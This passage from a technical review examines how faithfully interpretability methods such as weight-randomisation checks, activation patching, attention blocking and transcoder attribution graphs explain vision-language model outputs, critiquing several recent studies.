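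The result of a weight-randomisation test can depend on how one measures similarity. Suppose three patches score 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 before the weights are randomised, and 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 afterwards. The rank correlation is −1 because the order has reversed, but the cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of numbers, is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar discrepancy in a real image classifier. After randomisation, the classifier's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, but only 11 percent of the patches in the top tenth of one map were also in the top tenth of the other, about what one would expect by chance.

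*Playing the network backward* (2026) found a similar problem with a measure that compares edges. Two masking methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, still scored about 0.86 on this measure with two fully randomised classifiers, even though their rank correlation was low. Both methods divide the image into regions before they run the model, so the boundaries of those regions appear in the map regardless of the weights.

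Researchers also have not agreed on how much the maps must change for a method to pass. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a classifier for crop diseases. When only the final classifier was randomised, the correlation between the new maps and the originals was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.26. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, although SmoothGrad's maps had changed substantially in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

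The images also matter, because if each contains one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight that object, whether or not the model has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each model, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it passed this version of the check after failing the original. This version is also more informative, because the training determines which object a correct map should highlight.

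Passing this check shows very little, because a program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass easily. Its map would change completely whenever the weights changed. The check can rule out a method for purposes that depend on what the model learned, such as finding the model's mistakes, but it can't show that the method's scores are right.

Most of these results come from image classifiers, but *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) applied the check to CLIP. The paper introduced M2IB, which adds noise to the model's internal vectors and keeps only the information needed to match the image and text. M2IB's maps for both patches and words changed when the weights were randomized, and the paper concludes that the method passes. The evidence is mainly example heat maps, and Adebayo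 and colleagues' results are a reason to measure the changes numerically as well.

Generative VLMs would need a more detailed version of the check, because they combine a vision encoder with a language model. If randomising only the language model left the racket highlighted, the map would be showing what the vision encoder responds to most strongly, regardless of the question.

A heat map that responds to the model's weights can still be unreliable. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* reports that CLIP's heat maps can change while its prediction stays the same.

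## Changing the model's internal state

Activation patching is much more targeted than randomising a model's weights. It copies one internal state, such as the vector of a single image token at one layer, from one run of the model into another and leaves the rest alone. If the answer changes, that state affected it. Du and colleagues' recolouring experiment and Zhao and colleagues' swaps between medical scans both used this method.

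### Three runs and a recovery score

The usual procedure has three runs:

1. **Clean run:** give the model the original image and save its internal states.
2. **Corrupted run:** give it an altered image, for example one with added noise.
3. **Patched run:** give it the altered image again, but replace one internal state with the one saved from the clean run.

The recovery score is the share of the lost output that the replacement brings back:

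recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the output is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" for the question about a tennis racket. The output is 4 for the original photograph and −2 for a version without the racket. Restoring one image token raises it from −2 to 1, so the recovery score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5. A score below 0 means restoring the token moved the output away from the value for the original photograph, and a score above 1 means it moved the output past that value.

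Researchers can also go in the opposite direction and copy a corrupted state into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while breaking it tests whether it is necessary. The two can disagree completely. The table applies both to the earlier toy models, in which one patch and one word determine the output and the corrupted run hides both:

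| Toy model | Gain from restoring the patch | Loss from breaking the patch | Average | Loss minus gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both needed | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 0 | ½ | −1 |

The average is the patch's Shapley value, which was the same in all three models, and the last column is the Harsanyi dividend. Patching in both directions therefore recovers information that a single score per patch leaves out. A study that only restores states will miss the patch when the model needs both inputs, and one that only breaks states will miss it when either input is enough.

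Patching also takes a lot of compute. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) notes that each replacement takes its own run. Testing each of 576 image tokens in each of 32 layers would take 18,432 runs for one question, compared with 577 for occlusion. Researchers often replace large groups of tokens at once, which loses most of the detail of a heat map.

### Blocking attention

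Attention blocking, also called attention knockout, stops chosen tokens from attending to other tokens. A model computes a raw attention score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into weights with exponentials. Setting a raw score to minus infinity makes its weight exactly zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still one. For example, if a word's attention weights are 0.5 on the image and 0.3 and 0.2 on two earlier words, blocking the image raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The intervention therefore stops the word from attending to the image and also makes it depend more on text.

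Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, used attention blocking to find out which words read the image information. They gave two 7-billion-parameter models short videos with two descriptions in Italian, such as a girl walking on a carpet or on a path. They scored each description by its probability as the response and counted the more probable one as the model's choice. Then they stopped different parts of the text from reading the video, in all layers at once. The table shows the range over both models for questions about space and about causes:

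| Text that could not read the video | Choices that changed (percent) | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instruction | 5 to 8 | −0.8 to +0.1 |
| First description | 15 to 25 | −8.8 to −5.0 |
| Second description | 11 to 18 | −8.5 to −2.6 |
| Instruction and both descriptions | 20 to 26 | −15.5 to −10.6 |
| The response | 3 to 8 | −1.4 to +0.3 |

With the whole prompt blocked, accuracy fell to within 4 points of the models' accuracy with no video. Most of the useful image information apparently reached the answer through the words of the two descriptions. The instruction was only to choose the correct description, so it didn't specify what to look for.

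Accuracy can hide some of the effect of blocking. When Qwen2.5-VL's instruction was cut off from the video, 131 of the model's 1,600 choices on spatial questions changed, but accuracy barely changed because 66 became right and 65 became wrong. Before any blocking, the models correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about the order of events, partly because they tended to reject descriptions with "while" whatever the video showed. This makes changes in accuracy on those questions hard to interpret.

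*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) found a similar route in safety judgements. Blocking the final token's attention to all image tokens preserved at least 92 percent of the difference between a model's verdicts on two paired images. Blocking attention to the image tokens from the text after the image preserved only 24 to 56 percent. A map of the final token's attention to the image would therefore have shown a connection that the model could do without.

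Blocking tokens can also support a ranking based on attention. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) scored LLaVA-1.5's image tokens by the attention they received from text, then blocked attention from the text to some of them. Blocking the top 10 percent cut performance on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, by more than half, while blocking low-scored tokens had little effect. Attention weights can therefore identify image tokens that affect performance, at least for reading text, although attention often falls on the evidence even when the answer is wrong.

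### The blue banana

A model that is shown a blue banana and calls it yellow may have failed to detect the colour, or it may have detected the blue and answered from general knowledge. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. The models favoured the colour in the picture 58 to 96 percent of the time.

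They first trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. In the seven smaller models, the colour was decodable, meaning that a probe could read it from the state, a tenth of the way through the layers. The probes' AUC was above 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their confidence was about the same whether the model went on to answer with the colour in the picture or with the object's usual colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models detect the colour in the picture and then fail to act on it.

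They then patched nine of the models, with 100 pictures each. They ran a model on the blue banana and replaced its states at one layer with states from a run on an ordinary yellow banana:

| States replaced | Answers that changed from the picture's colour to the usual colour |
| --- | --- |
| All tokens | 60 to 84 percent |
| Image tokens only | 51 to 84 percent |
| Text tokens only | 0 to 2 percent |
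| Last token only | 0 to 1 percent |

The first row is less informative than it looks. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's states, so once every state comes from the yellow-banana run, the rest of the calculation is the same as in that run and the model answers "yellow". Replacing every token's state at any other layer would give the same first word, so the result doesn't show that the chosen layer is special or which patches mattered.

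A change to "yellow" doesn't show that the model used prior knowledge either, since yellow is also the colour in the second picture. Using states from a picture of a green banana would be a better test. If the answer became "green", the model would be taking the colour from the new states, and if it became "yellow", it would be relying on prior knowledge about bananas.

The other rows show that, at the layers tested, the information that determined the answer was still mostly in the image tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, however, replacing the image tokens alone changed 57 percent of the answers, replacing the text tokens alone changed none, and replacing everything changed 82 percent. At least a quarter of the answers therefore changed only when image and text states changed together, which is cross-modal synergy in the model's internal states. In the three largest models, replacing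 the image tokens alone had the full effect.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer from the last row that patching the last token, a standard technique for text-only models, doesn't work for VLMs. But a model computes its next word from the last token's vector in the final layer, so replacing that vector has to work. Replacing it in an earlier layer can fail because later layers still copy the colour from the image tokens into the last token's vector.

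Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, did get results from the last token with the same collection of pictures. They kept the picture fixed and changed the question, asking what colour a strawberry is either "here" or "usually". In the deeper layers, copying the last token's state from either run into the other changed more than half of the answers.

Lietzow and colleagues also found 8 to 24 attention heads per model that seemed to supply the usual colour. Switching these heads off at the last token changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers that had given the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers that had matched the picture. This is better evidence that visual information competes with stored knowledge, because the picture was the same in both runs. The heads may still respond partly to the wording of the question. When they chose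 heads by changing the picture instead, switching those heads off changed up to 41 percent of the answers that had matched the picture.

A heat map would not show whether a model relied on sight or on prior knowledge. A model needs the banana's colour to answer "blue", but it needs the shape to recognise a banana and answer "yellow" from general knowledge. Colour and shape are in the same patches, so a faithful map could highlight the banana in either case. If the banana is blue, the answer shows which source the model relied on, but if it is an ordinary yellow banana, sight and prior knowledge both lead to "yellow", and neither the answer nor the map can distinguish them.

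### Do the important tokens lie on the object?

Kumar S and colleagues patched image tokens one at a time and compared each token's recovery score with its position. They gave CLIP photographs with descriptions such as "the lady with the blue shirt", corrupted the photographs with noise, and restored single tokens in the vision encoder. They measured position by the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the person or object described:

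overlap = area shared by patch and box / area covered by either

Across 100 examples, the correlation between recovery and overlap was 0.062. In six larger models, it ranged from 0.001 to 0.091 with one kind of noise and from −0.022 to 0.052 with blur. These low correlations are the basis for the paper's conclusion that tokens with strong effects often lie outside the target.

However, the overlap score is a poor measure of location. If a patch lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size, the overlap is only 0.05, because the shared area is one patch and the total area is 20. One of their main examples is a token with a recovery score of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049. They present it as a causal token that hardly touches the target, but a patch completely inside a box of about 20 patches would have the same overlap. On a 14-by-14 grid, such a box would cover about a tenth of the photograph.

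Differences in box size can also weaken the correlation. For example, two images might have 100 patches each, with a box of 4 patches in the first and 40 in the second. If every token inside a box has a recovery score of 0.5 and every other token has 0, the effects match the boxes perfectly. But each token inside a box has an overlap of 0.25 in the first image and 0.025 in the second, so the correlation over both images is only 0.53.

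Kumar S and colleagues also compared the tokens that had the largest effects with the tokens that overlapped the box most. The two lists shared at most about two tokens on average. This comparison has the same weakness. If a box contains 40 whole patches, all 40 tie for the highest overlap. Ten chosen arbitrarily from those 40 would share only 2.5 tokens on average with the ten most causal tokens, even if those were all inside the box.

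The conclusion may still be right. Box size probably isn't the whole explanation, because a correlation of 0.53 is far above 0.062 and several of the tokens with large effects in CLIP didn't touch the box at all. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*. When ten models named the main object in a photograph, the answer depended on some of the tokens on the object and a few in the background. Many tokens with high attention weights were unnecessary.

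Scoring each patch by the share of it that lies inside the box, instead of using the overlap score, would remove much of the doubt, because every patch entirely inside the box would score 1. Even then, a token outside the box could carry information about the object.

### Choosing what to corrupt

Activation patching can find only states that carry information that differs between its two runs. If the runs differ only in the colour of a racket, patching finds states that carry the colour and misses those that carry only the fact that the object is a racket. If noise covers the whole photograph in one run, patching can find states that carry any information the model needs from it.

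The kind of corruption can also change the size of an effect. In Kumar S and colleagues' experiments, the strongest single token's average recovery score was 0.54 with noise and 0.80 with blur in Qwen2.5, but 0.95 with noise and 0.64 with blur in LLaVA-1.5. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that added noise can put a model in a state unlike any that occurred in training and may produce illusory results. People raise the same objection to masked photographs. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) nevertheless adds enough noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, which creates a large but nonspecific difference between the runs.

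*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) replaced noise with counterfactual edits, which are realistic changes to one feature of an image. For a question such as "Is the object red?", a language model suggested another colour, such as green, then one program outlined the object and another repainted it. The researchers made similar edits to objects and to relations between objects. They inspected the results and discarded about 10 percent, mostly because the edit had failed or had changed something else. They also kept only questions that the vision-language model answered correctly for the original image and wrongly for the edited one. Like the filter in MedGround-Bench, this favours cases where the model cannot answer correctly using only information outside the edited region.

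In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, restoring the image tokens helped most in the early layers, and restoring the question's words helped most after about layer 15. Information about objects moved from image to text earlier than information about attributes or relations.

Wang and colleagues then looked for attention heads that helped or harmed the answers. They replaced each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. In LLaVA, the main helpful heads for attributes, objects and relations were all different, but the same three heads were harmful in each category. The model may therefore use different heads to answer "Is there a racket?" and "Is the racket red?", even if the two heat maps look the same.

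Removing the ten most harmful heads raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7 to 88.5 percent. Removing the ten most helpful ones lowered it to 82.3 percent, and removing ten random heads left it at 84.6 percent. Wang and colleagues chose the heads and measured the gains on the same questions, so the gain is probably overstated. When they strengthened the helpful heads and weakened the harmful ones, then tested LLaVA on POPE, its accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.8 points, so the heads seem to have a small general effect. All the questions in the main experiment had only two possible answers, so the results may not apply to counting or longer reasoning.

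The choice of replacement also matters. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced the outputs for image tokens with their average, zeros, random noise or a randomly chosen real image token. The average was the safest choice because it usually disturbed early layers the least. Results with real tokens depended on which token was drawn. Even a careful replacement swaps a whole vector, which may hold colour, shape and position together. Transcoders are one attempt to separate these.

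### When another part of the model takes over

A model can sometimes route information around a blocked connection. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, showed this by comparing patching with attention blocking on the same tasks. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image and replaced the states of the question's words, in every layer, with those from a run on a second image with a different answer. The image tokens then supported one answer and the words supported the other. Separately, they blocked attention and measured the change in accuracy. The table gives the results for natural images:

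| Task | Answers that followed the words (patching) | Final token could not read the image (blocking) | Question could not read the image (blocking) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming an object | 3 percent | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relative position of two objects | 91 percent | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Position of one object | 90 percent | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

When the model names an object, patching indicates that the final token gets the answer directly from the image tokens, but blocking that connection did not hurt performance. To resolve this, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of pure noise and restored only the states of the question's words. The model still named the object correctly 82 percent of the time. Those states already contained the answer, but the model used them only when the image tokens were no longer available.

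This is the same situation as in the toy model where either input suffices, but inside the network. Blocking a connection shows whether the model can do without it, while patching with a conflicting image shows which source the model follows when both are present. A claim that a model "doesn't use" a connection therefore needs a patching test with a conflicting image.

The results also limit what one can conclude from the blue banana example. Text tokens had almost no effect there, but a question about colour resembles naming an object. Text tokens might have mattered most for a question about position. The text also became more important for naming objects when Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt. Testa and colleagues always listed the two descriptions, which may be one reason their models relied so heavily on the text.

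Whether a model needs to keep attending to the image can also depend on how it answers. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to count objects. Blocking attention to the image while the model wrote a direct answer had no measurable effect, provided that the question tokens had been able to attend to it. When the model reasoned step by step first, the same block lowered accuracy. Osaka and colleagues caution that unchanged accuracy doesn't mean image information is absent or unused, because other routes can compensate and some answers can become correct while others become wrong.

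Compensation also happens between attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding from text-only models that backup components compensate for about 70 percent of the effect of a removed one. Removing a head that adds 1 to a logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.3. Kim and colleagues found that in 80 percent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 percent of the logit. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) also reports that patching single heads in the vision encoder recovered very little, although patching whole layers showed that the encoder mattered.

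Kim and colleagues responded by switching off many random combinations of heads and fitting a formula with one coefficient per head, much as some attribution methods do with patches. The formula's predictions correlated with the actual logits at above 0.88 in all ten models. Keeping the heads it ranked highest preserved the answer better than keeping those that attended most to the image. But the formula adds up each head's separate effect, so it can't represent two heads that back each other up. The researchers had to remove many more heads to destroy an answer than they had to keep to preserve it, which suggests that such backups are common.

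Suppressing a word in the output doesn't necessarily remove the concept behind it. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the direction for a visual concept from a model's internal states. This could stop the model from mentioning the concept, but internal activity related to it rose sharply.

### Information that is present but unused

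The probes in the blue-banana study could read the colour from the models' internal states, but a model may never use information that a probe can find. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this in a small vision transformer that they had trained to count black shapes. It gives its answer from a summary token, as CLIP's image encoder does. They trained probes to read the count from different tokens, and also copied the tokens between images with different counts:

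| Token | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On a shape | Middle | Only weakly | Yes |
| On a shape | Final | Yes, over 90 percent of the time | No |
| Summary token | Middle | Yes, about 90 percent of the time | No |
| Summary token | Final | Yes | Yes |

The tokens on shapes contained the count most clearly in layers too late for them to influence the answer, so a probe would have picked out the wrong layers.

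In the middle layers, Huang and Chang patched between an image with two shapes and another with only the first of them. When they copied the first shape's token from the two-shape run to the same place in the one-shape run, the answer changed from one to two. The image patch at that place looked identical in both images, so its token must have picked up information about the other shape. A heat map that highlighted this patch would correctly identify the token that mattered, but nothing visible in the patch would explain why the answers differed.

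These results come from one small model and very simple images, and the patching covered 20 pairs. They still show that information can be decodable from a model's internal state without being used to produce the answer. This matters most for the cases where a VLM called a blue banana yellow. Probes detected the blue in those cases, but patching in states from a yellow banana could not test whether it had any influence, because the answer was already "yellow". Prior knowledge may have outweighed the blue, or the later layers may never have used it.

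## Tracing features from image patches to words

To follow one property of an object, such as its colour, through a network, researchers have to separate it from everything else in the same vector and then work out what it affects. They developed tools for this on text-only models, and two studies from 2026 applied the tools to a VLM.

### Sparse substitutes for a layer

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a step called the MLP, which processes each token separately. An MLP contains thousands of units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret.

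Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a substitute for the MLP called a transcoder. For an input vector x, it computes

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. The feature's encoder vector, a row of W_enc, determines how strongly it responds to x. Its decoder vector, a column of W_dec, is what it adds to the output when it is active. Training minimises

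‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (sum of the activations)

The first term keeps the output close to the MLP's, and the second pushes most activations to zero. Later versions often drop the second term and keep only the few dozen largest activations for each token. Ideally, each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as a racket.

A sparse autoencoder has the same form as a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce its input vector. It can therefore be used to identify the features in a vector, while a transcoder also approximates how the MLP turns one vector into another.

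### From one feature to the next

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced the MLPs throughout a text-only model and drew the result as an attribution graph. A graph covers one input and one output. Its nodes include the input tokens, the active features and the most probable next words, and each edge is the amount that one node adds to another:

edge from s to t = activation of s × local weight from s to t

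The local weight is the rate at which feature t's input rises with feature s's activation. If both features belong to the same token, the direct part of this weight is the dot product of s's decoder vector and t's encoder vector. If attention carries the information to another token, the attention weight is also a factor.

Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights, and the factors that rescale each vector to a standard size, at their values from the original run. This makes everything between two features linear, so the edges into a feature and its constant terms add up exactly to its input. Each edge is an input-times-gradient score with a constant gradient.

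For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?" The chain from the racket's image token to the answer might look like this:

1. The image token's vector has a dot product of 2.5 with the encoder vector of a racket feature. The feature's bias is −0.5, so its activation is 2.
2. At the answer position, an attention head gives this token a weight of 0.5. The head transforms the racket feature's decoder vector, and the result has a dot product of 3 with the encoder vector of a second feature, "the object in question is present". The local weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3.
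3. The word "racket" in the question adds 2 to the second feature, which has a bias of −3. Its activation is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2.
4. The second feature has a local weight of 1.5 on the logit for "yes", so it raises that logit by 3.

A heat map would give the patch and the word one score each. Tracing the features also shows that the model needed both, because the second feature would stay at zero if either were missing.

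However, fixing the attention weights omits the effect of features on those weights. Suppose the racket feature also increases the attention to its token. If its activation doubled to 4, the graph would predict 4 × 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 5 for the second feature's activation. But if the attention weight rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the true value would be 4 × 0.8 × 3 + 2 − 3 = 8.6. Ameisen and colleagues describe text prompts for which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless". In a multiple-choice example, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified B as the right answer. Questions about images could easily cause the same problem when finding the right object is the hard part.

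A transcoder also never matches its MLP perfectly. The graph puts the difference, MLP(x) − TC(x), into an error node, which has edges to later nodes but no incoming edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that adding the errors back makes the substitute model's output identical to the original's, but only for the input in question. This match is no evidence that the transcoders approximate the MLPs well. Transcoders that always output zero would produce the same match, because the error nodes would then contain everything the MLPs computed.

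### Six fingers counted as five

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for Google's Gemma 3 4B. Its vision encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens, which enter a language model with 34 layers. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of these layers, using text, captioned photographs and questions about images. Each transcoder had about 164,000 features, of which at most 48 could be active for any token.

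Pruning kept the nodes that accounted for 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that accounted for 98 percent of what remained. A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor and usually contained fewer than 2,000 features. Identifying what each of about 1,000 features responded to took another 20 hours of processor time. People then labelled the features and grouped similar ones to get a diagram small enough to read.

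In one case, the model was given a photograph of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", and it answered 5. Its logit for "6" was no higher than its logits for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph showed a fairly direct path from the image tokens, through features that combined the look of a hand with the number five, to the answer. Some features for the number two were also active, perhaps because hands come in pairs. So the model seems to have recognised a hand and produced the usual number without counting.

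A heat map would probably have highlighted the hand whether or not the model had counted the fingers. The graph is more informative because it shows a possible intermediate step. The reason the model failed to count is less clear. In their main text, Yang and colleagues say that features for the digit 6 were suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers. In the appendix, they report finding no feature for six, or for six objects, anywhere in the graph, and they lean towards the explanation that the vision encoder never passed on information about the extra finger.

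The graph can't show whether the encoder lost the sixth finger or other features suppressed a feature for six. It contains only active features, so that feature would be missing either way. An intervention might separate the two explanations, but the account of this case includes none. If the hand-and-five features were suppressing a correct count, switching them off should make "6" more likely than "7". If the count never reached the language model, switching them off should give "6" no such advantage.

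The feature labels may also be wrong. Besides a general collection of images, Yang and colleagues used 20 to 100 pictures related to the image they were tracing, such as 30 pictures of sea otters for a sea otter image. They say this made features easier to interpret, but a feature that responds to wet fur would look like a sea otter feature in those pictures. Similarly, a feature for hands and a feature for five fingers would be hard to tell apart in ordinary pictures of hands.

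The graphs also start at the image tokens, after the vision encoder has mixed information between patches. To show which part of a photograph a token represents, Yang and colleagues used attention rollout inside the encoder, but warn that the resulting maps sometimes miss the relevant region. Linking image patches to tokens therefore still depends on a static heat map. Extending the transcoders into the encoder could help, but *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found this difficult in CLIP. Performance stayed close to normal when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for all tokens.

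### Turning Mars into Earth

Yang and colleagues tested their circuits by changing feature activations. To set a feature to a chosen value, they multiplied the change in its activation by the feature's decoder vector and added the result to the model's internal state. In circuit patching, they moved a group of features from one graph to another.

In their main example, the prompt was "This is the planet" and the image showed either Mars or Earth. They traced the model on both images, then returned to the Mars run, suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers, and switched on the features for Earth. Later features and the model's answer changed to Earth. The original graph for Mars also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, an association that a map of the photograph could not show because neither was in the picture.

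The experiment is good evidence that these features can control the answer, but weaker evidence for the path in the graph, because inserting enough information about Earth at almost any point before the answer might have the same effect. Yang and colleagues judged the results by inspection and give no success rate over many images. They also did not compare the chosen features with others of similar strength.

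They also ran the interventions on the version of Gemma with transcoders in place of its MLPs. If a feature exists only in the transcoder, changing it will still have the predicted effect in that version. The planet experiment is therefore causal evidence about the substitute model, and it applies to Gemma itself only as far as the two models work the same way.

### Do transcoders find better patches?

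Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, used transcoders to make ordinary attribution maps, again for Gemma 3 4B. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders with 40,960 features per layer. For each word in a caption, they calculated

score = Σ (activation of feature) × (decoder vector · gradient of the word's logit)

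with the gradient taken at the MLP's output. Combining the scores for all features and layers at one image token gives the score of that patch. They then removed the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scored patches and measured the change in the word's probability.

In the examples shown, patches chosen with transcoders usually matched the word better, and removing them lowered its probability more. Unlike the planet experiment, this test changes the input to the VLM and measures the effect. However, the comparison gives only individual examples and no average over the dataset, so it can't show how often transcoders do better or by how much.

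It is also unclear why the two maps should differ. The reconstructed output is the sum of every feature's decoder vector times its activation, plus a constant. If the patch scores are plain sums, they equal the reconstructed output times the gradient, regardless of which features produced it, so two perfect reconstructions would give the same map except for the constants. The transcoders left 4.9 percent of the variance in the MLP's output unexplained, and the autoencoders left 4.8 percent. Any advantage would then have to come from these remaining errors or the constants, rather than from better features.

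Damianos and colleagues also paired photographs with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scored patches changed almost nothing, and the patches had no obvious connection to the answer. The researchers conclude that the method doesn't find visual evidence where there is none.

This control is useful, but the masking result is mostly evidence about the model rather than the attribution method. If an answer doesn't depend on the photograph, removing any ten patches will leave it unchanged, even if a bad method had scored those patches very highly. A faithful method should give the patches small scores compared with those for questions about the image. The graphs are more relevant because they had very few connections from the image tokens to the answer. A harder control would use a question like the one about the tennis racket, with a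 racket in the photograph and a model that says "yes" whatever it is shown. A method that only matches words to objects would pass the arithmetic control but fail this one.

### Predicting hallucinations

If the graphs reflect how a model works, their shape might differ when the model hallucinates. Damianos and colleagues tested this on 150 responses to HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had labelled 100 responses as hallucinated and 50 as correct. For each graph, the researchers computed five quantities, such as the average length of its paths and how evenly activation was spread over the features. They then used a simple classifier to predict the label from these quantities.

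The classifier reached an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The uncertainty is large because there were so few responses, and a standard approximation gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.59 to 0.77. The random baseline happened to score 0.55.

The most influential quantity was the distance in tokens between the start and end of a path, which averaged 64 for hallucinated responses and 70 for correct ones. This could partly reflect the length of the question or the response. A classifier given only these lengths would be an easy check, and another could use the model's own confidence. Damianos and colleagues don't claim to outperform detectors that use the model's output. Even much more accurate predictions wouldn't show that the graphs are faithful, since a quantity can predict mistakes without describing how they arise.

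### Whether the graphs are causal

Yang and colleagues write that their circuits "represent genuine causal mechanisms". Damianos and colleagues call transcoders a causal proxy for the model's computation, but they also advise readers to treat the resulting traces as "diagnostic approximations". "Diagnostic approximations" fits the evidence better, because an attribution graph is computed on a linear substitute for the model, without any intervention. It becomes part of a causal explanation only when someone tests its predictions on the original model.

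A transcoder can produce the same output as the original network but compute it differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) showed this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input number separately. When one input made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this input and produced a memorised output, though the original network had no such feature. Similarly, a transcoder trained on many ordinary hands could learn a single hand-and-five feature even if Gemma processed the hand and the number separately, and the six-finger graph doesn't rule this out.

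Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They tested other transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, using only text, and compared the Jacobian of the MLP with that of the transcoder. A Jacobian gives the rate at which each output changes with each input, and paths in an attribution graph depend on these rates. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Almost all of it came from features that closely copied a single neuron, and the other features together reached only 0.05.

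Those other features also tended to change when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. Of the million features in their largest transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the second run. A simpler substitute, which kept only the most active neurons and applied a small learned correction, reproduced the model's predictions better than the transcoders. Olah cautions that a perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable, because a network's Jacobian includes side effects of storing many concepts in the same neurons. Still, 0.3 is low enough to make the exact edge weights doubtful.

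Yang and colleagues suggest cross-layer transcoders as an improvement, because their graphs contained many near-duplicate visual features. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to all later layers, so one feature can replace a series of copies. But this also makes it easier to skip steps that the model really performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a small logical network with a known mechanism, cross-layer transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same output. Similarly, a path from "hand" to "five" to the answer could become two separate paths, and the graph would be shorter and easier to read.

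### Stronger tests

Research on other kinds of model includes several checks that would make these graphs more convincing. The simplest is to report how much of a graph starts at error nodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' text examples, which used a separate transcoder for each layer, as both VLM studies did, only 37 percent of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt. Losses compound along a path, so if features account for 78 percent of the input at each of four steps, 0.78⁴, or 37 percent, is left at the end.

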